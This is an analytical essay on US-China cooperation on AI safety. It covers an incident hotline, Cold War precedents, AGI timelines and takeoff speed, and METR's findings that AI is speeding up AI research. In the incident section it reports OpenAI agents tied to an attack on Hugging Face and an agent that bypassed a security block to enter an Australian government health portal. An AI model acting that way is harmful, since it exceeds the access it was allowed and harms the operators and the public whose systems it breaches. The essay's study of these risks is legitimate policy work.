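Chinese and Western scientists kept meeting when their governments did not, through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose conveners include Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. They met in England in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in 2025. The Beijing meeting produced the red lines on self-copying and self-improving systems. In Venice the scientists asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies and to fund research on verification. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had also met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023.

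Participants in such meetings cannot commit their governments, but Chinese participants seldom stray far from what Beijing will tolerate, so their views can be a useful guide to its position. At a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, leading Chinese experts rejected American calls to slow down, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI strategy, compared AI with civil aviation, which has safety standards and compulsory incident reports but no limit on progress. The experts also supported cooperating with the United States on safety, so their overall position is almost exactly the middle course.

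Unofficial scientific cooperation has mattered in arms control before. In 1986 an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to put American seismic instruments near the Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk. The two governments ran joint measurements at each other's test sites in 1988, and in 1990 they ratified a treaty, signed in 1974, that limited the size of underground tests.

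### How an incident channel would work

The governments at each end of the Cold War hotline controlled the weapons, but AI companies usually learn about an accident before governments do, and sometimes they learn late. OpenAI took a week to link the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. In June 2026 another of its agents bypassed a security block and got into an Australian government health portal, and the company did not apologise publicly until 28 September, according to CCTV.

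Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would therefore need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. California passed such a law in 2025. It generally gives companies 15 days to report, which is far too slow for an attack in progress, but shortens the limit to 24 hours when there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

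The two governments would then need to agree on when to notify each other. Triolo expects the trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan would require serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold could leave officials with too many minor reports, but Chan's might have excluded the Hugging Face attack, which did no physical harm but from which researchers learned a great deal. A sensible design might use routine reports for near misses and urgent calls for incidents that cause damage.

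*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, proposes deadlines for notification, a list of information to share and consequences for failing to report. It also proposes that China and the United States first agree on which model behaviours count as a severe loss of control. Washington has not publicly accepted such consequences.

Technical staff, perhaps at the countries' AI safety institutions, would answer most messages. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, published a proposal that he drafted with an AI model. He would include the Chinese military and the Ministry of State Security in the wider dialogue, because civilian regulators could not discuss some of the worst risks.

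The channel's main purpose is to stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose Beijing finds an American AI agent in a power company's network and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Washington sent it. If Washington would report 80 per cent of real accidents, but would falsely claim an accident in 40 per cent of deliberate attacks, a message would lower Beijing's estimate to 18 per cent and silence would raise it to 56 per cent. But if Washington learned of only 30 per cent of accidents in time to report them, a message would raise the estimate to 36 per cent, because a larger share of messages would be false. The channel's credibility therefore depends on the duty of companies to report accidents. Technical evidence sent with the message, such as the agent's activity records, would also help.

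### Comparison with the Cold War hotlines

The dialogue and channel are confidence-building measures that neither side can use to check or enforce anything. War on the Rocks judges them on that basis and finds the Cold War record moderately encouraging.

In June 1963, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a teleprinter hotline, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their leaders could exchange messages. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* in June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft he was sending were going to investigate the attack, not to join the war. A channel for AI would need to carry the same sort of message, explaining actions that the other side might misread.

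Other agreements made communication between the superpowers more routine. Under a 1971 agreement, each promised to notify the other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might cause a nuclear detonation. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea gave naval officers a regular occasion to discuss dangerous manoeuvres. From 1987 the two governments set up permanent centres to exchange notifications, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. Obama used the cyber link in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election.

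Washington and Beijing have a worse record of answering each other. After an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, Chinese officials left the American ambassador's calls unanswered for hours. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing has tended to withhold contact when it is angry, which is when a crisis channel is most useful. Routine exchanges between technical staff might survive a quarrel better than calls between ministers.

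A channel between governments also cannot prevent mistakes inside one of them. CCTV, citing CNN, says that an American analyst's chatbot wrongly identified nuclear material aboard a merchant ship, and that American forces were about to board when an American officer rechecked the claim and found the error, which prevented the boarding. War on the Rocks says that what seems to be the same episode nearly "started a war" with China.

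### Whether safety cooperation makes the race worse

Safety research can restart a race, as the earlier worked example showed, and sharing it could do the same. Suppose shared research cut the higher risks in that example to 30 per cent if both states race and 20 per cent if one does. A mutual race would then be worth 0.42 to each state instead of 0.30, but mutual restraint, worth 0.70, would break down without strong enforcement. The research would leave both states worse off if, without it, the chance that both would hold back had been more than 30 per cent.

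That chance looks lower at present. Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not. If both countries are going to race anyway, making the race safer is a gain. The calculation would change if they came close to an agreement that depended on fear of an accident.

Safety cooperation can also leak capabilities. Joint testing might require access to models that American officials say Chinese companies already copy. An incident report might describe a software flaw before everyone has fixed it. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report such flaws to the government within 48 hours, and Western researchers suspect that Chinese intelligence uses them. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information. Delaying the technical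 details would reduce the risk, though an urgent warning may be useless without them.

The objection that talks can replace real limits fits the 2026 record fairly well. The Center for American Progress had urged the governments to start discussing pacing in September, but their announced agreement did not mention it. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. The nuclear precedent is also a warning. In August 1963, weeks after the hotline agreement, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Public alarm about fallout subsided, and the superpowers moved their tests underground and tested more than before.

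Supporters reply that modest cooperation helps governments prepare for limits on AI development. Governments cannot agree to stop development when AI becomes dangerous unless they have agreed on what counts as dangerous, and the incident channel requires a first version of that definition. Companies that already report accidents at home would find it easier to report them under a treaty. Officials would also learn whether the other side's warnings are honest.

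Bessent said in his November speech, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Abiri would also have them discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which would move the talks from advice towards obligations.

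Building such habits takes time. The superpowers took nine years to get from the hotline to their first limits on missiles, and nuclear weapons were changing much more slowly then than AI is now.

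## How timelines and takeoff speed change the choice

Governments may have less than nine years before AGI arrives. How much a late start would hurt them depends on how fast AI improves afterwards. The arrival date and the speed of improvement are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. AGI could arrive in 2028 and then improve slowly because experiments and chip production hold it back, or arrive in 2045 and lead to superintelligence within months. Each combination of date and speed favours a different strategy.

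| | Slow takeoff (years) | Fast takeoff (months) |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI within about three years** | Competition on adoption, plus safety cooperation that can grow into limits. Rivals catch up before a lead decides anything, and governments can learn from early accidents. | Dominance if people can probably control the result, an emergency pause if they probably cannot. A lead could be decisive, but there is no time for a full treaty. |
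| **AGI in ten years or more** | Ordinary competition with confidence-building measures. Leads are temporary, and a follower has time to build its own chips. | Verified mutual restraint or joint development, agreed in advance. Once takeoff starts, it is too late to negotiate. |

An American official who expects AGI soon has some reason to race, because the United States has most of the advanced chips now and China cannot replace them within three years. But a short timeline also gives engineers less time to learn how to control a superintelligence. If they need five years and have two, the winner will build something it cannot control. Short timelines therefore make winning more feasible but less valuable, and which effect is larger depends on how hard superintelligence is to control.

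Long timelines give diplomats time to design and test inspections, but they also give China time to make its own chipmaking machines, after which American export controls would lose most of their effect. If the US government expected AGI in the 2040s, it would do best to trade its advantage for an agreement before the controls weakened, but a Chinese government with the same expectation would have reason to wait for better terms.

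The arrival date of AGI also depends on what governments do. A race brings AGI closer, so officials who race because they expect it soon make their forecast more likely to come true.

### What a six-month lead is worth

In the earlier illustration, AI research became ten times as fast once a laboratory reached a certain threshold. If the rival reaches it six months after the leader instead of three, the leader makes progress that would have taken five years at the old pace before the rival speeds up. The rival can then cover the same ground in another six months, so the leader has only a short time to use its advantage.

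The advantage gained from a small breach of an agreement grows in the same way. If both sides had promised to stay below the threshold and one secretly crossed it, three undetected months would give that side two and a half years' worth of progress. Breakout time would shrink by a factor of ten, so inspectors quick enough for a slow takeoff would be far too late.

If research only doubled in speed, the six-month lead would equal a year of progress at the old pace, and the three-month breach would equal six months. A competitor could tolerate either. The choice of strategy therefore depends heavily on the size of the speed-up. Outsiders got their first serious measurement of it in late 2026.

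### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

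Mowshowitz quotes METR's findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and thought that AI assistance probably accounted for most of it by October. It saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the work. Chan and Huamani also report, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that the speed-up might be limited to tasks a computer can grade and not extend to messier ones.

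Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of research labour. Progress comes from training compute as well as better methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by roughly the square of the improvement in methods, or four to nine times after allowing for uncertainty. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guesses that the required speed-up is now about ten times. Anthropic staff using the best internal model put their own speed-up at about 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic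 using AI to speed up its own development?*, though informal polls of this kind are unreliable.

By the same arithmetic, the tenfold example is far from what METR measured. On Cotra's simple assumptions, making overall progress ten times as fast would require researchers to work roughly 200 to 360 times as fast, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Copies of an AI system that could do the whole job might supply that much labour, but assistants that help human researchers would not.

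Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Salvaggio (*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026) notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic might therefore have wanted investors to believe in the speed-up, but in August it had publicly said that the acceleration was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), the wording was less certain in a private version of the August document, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

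The figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. A Chinese official reading this is likely to be alarmed, because it suggests that an American company may have doubled its speed but doesn't let the official see why or whether it will last.

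Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI data in which its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks worth two to four hours of human work rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Part of the gain may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over. The agents did 79 per cent of the monitoring of training runs without help, but only 25 per cent of the coding for the systems that run finished models. Staff who worked on the main training stage of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all its central ideas. For its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with an AI assistant.

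### The sceptics

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the most detailed sceptical case, using the companies' own figures. He calculates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, agents can handle real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and he finds that the gap between forecasts and real work has been growing. He adds that some of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

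Naam and METR mostly measure different things. A researcher can work much faster with an assistant that often fails if its work is quick to check, and Anthropic told METR that most of the speed-up came from this kind of help. Naam's figures are therefore weak evidence against the present acceleration. They are better evidence that AI cannot yet replace researchers, and a fast takeoff would probably require AI that can. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a September survey of the research, likewise finds that some systems have improved how they improve themselves in limited settings, but that no study has established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

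### How far apart the forecasts are

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within days of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By this they mean a system so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

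These forecasts change a lot. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Even the most aggressive of their August models gave less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's report three months later. A model that underestimated progress by that much could also overestimate it.

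Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones calls this an outlier even among people who worry about AI, most of whom expect such dangers to be a few years away. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50 per cent likely. Early in the year, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei gave a 90 per cent chance that what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre would exist within ten years. At the other extreme, Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2041 near zero.

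The evidence from 2026 makes the top row of the table more likely than it was a year ago. It helps much less in determining which column applies, because a measured doubling could be followed by either further compounding or a plateau.

### What an extra year or two would buy

An invented example is the easiest way to assess Amodei's claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose making advanced AI safe will take between six months and 20 years, with each doubling within that range equally likely. If AGI is one year away, the work has a 19 per cent chance of being finished in time. One extra year raises this to 38 per cent and a second to 49 per cent. If AGI is five years away, an extra year raises the chance only from 62 to 67 per cent.

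So the claim is plausible if timelines are short, which is also when extra time is hardest to get. It fails if MIRI is right that present methods cannot produce a safe superintelligence, since a year or two would then be far too little. It also assumes that companies would use the time for safety. A recent delay at Anthropic is a small test of this. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that the company would not start the main training stage of its next top model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other staff were following. The company had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and begun training sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal. But smaller-scale research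 continued, so the effective delay was somewhat less than six weeks.

The timing of a pause also matters. Amodei compares studying the models of 2023 to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By the same logic, a year spent studying next year's models could teach more than a year spent on today's. Waiting for more advanced models before pausing is sensible in a slow takeoff but reckless in a fast one, when the best time to pause might last a few weeks.

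A pause also needs a test for ending it. OpenAI's leaders answered Amodei within hours, proposing a limit on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limit would rise as companies proved that their safeguards worked, and the first check would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, OpenAI wants to track ability by how accurately a model predicts text, but its chief scientist concedes that laboratories calculate this differently, so outsiders could not easily compare their figures.

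American companies could probably slow down for a limited time without China's agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. An American slowdown would give them less to follow. Giving up compute would also cause only a short delay, since a laboratory whose effective compute grows tenfold a year would fall back by less than four months if that compute were halved. Delaying only the public release of models would protect the lead even better, but it would do little about loss of control, because companies use their unreleased models to speed up research. These margins are too small for a unilateral slowdown of two years.

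### Policies that suit every cell

Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it would be too slow for crucial events in 2027, and equally bad if it fails when those events come later. An all-out race fails this test if takeoff is slow, because it sacrifices safety for a lead that will not last, and waiting for a complete treaty fails it if AGI is a year away.

Protecting models from theft is worthwhile whether AGI comes soon or late. If it comes soon, Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for building a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the model itself, which would end the US lead and put a dangerous system in more hands. If it comes late, good security makes it harder for anyone to break an agreement by using stolen work.

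Company reporting also passes this test. Fist and colleagues want companies to disclose how far they have automated their research, and favour measures that have few downsides if the danger never arrives and do not penalise the more careful laboratories. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report critical incidents, including internal ones, within 72 hours. In the tenfold example, 72 hours would be a month of progress at the old pace, so the deadline might have to be shorter. Verification tools are also worth building now, even though they would probably not be ready for an AGI in 2027. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which was signed by employees, asks for the "option to buy time", which governments can have without using.

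One of Amodei's proposals would slow development more in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one. Suppose the first generation of models took six months to build and each later one took half as long as the last. Five generations would then take less than a year, and four 90-day waits could add about another year. If each generation took two years, a 90-day wait would hardly matter. In a fast takeoff, though, the United States could maintain the rule alone only as long as its lead lasted.

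Tighter chip controls, which Fist and colleagues also recommend, do less well. They help most if AGI is close and American companies use the extra lead to be careful. Over fifteen years, they would mostly give China a reason to finish building its own chip industry. In a fast takeoff, they could add to the fear of permanent defeat that makes an attack more likely.
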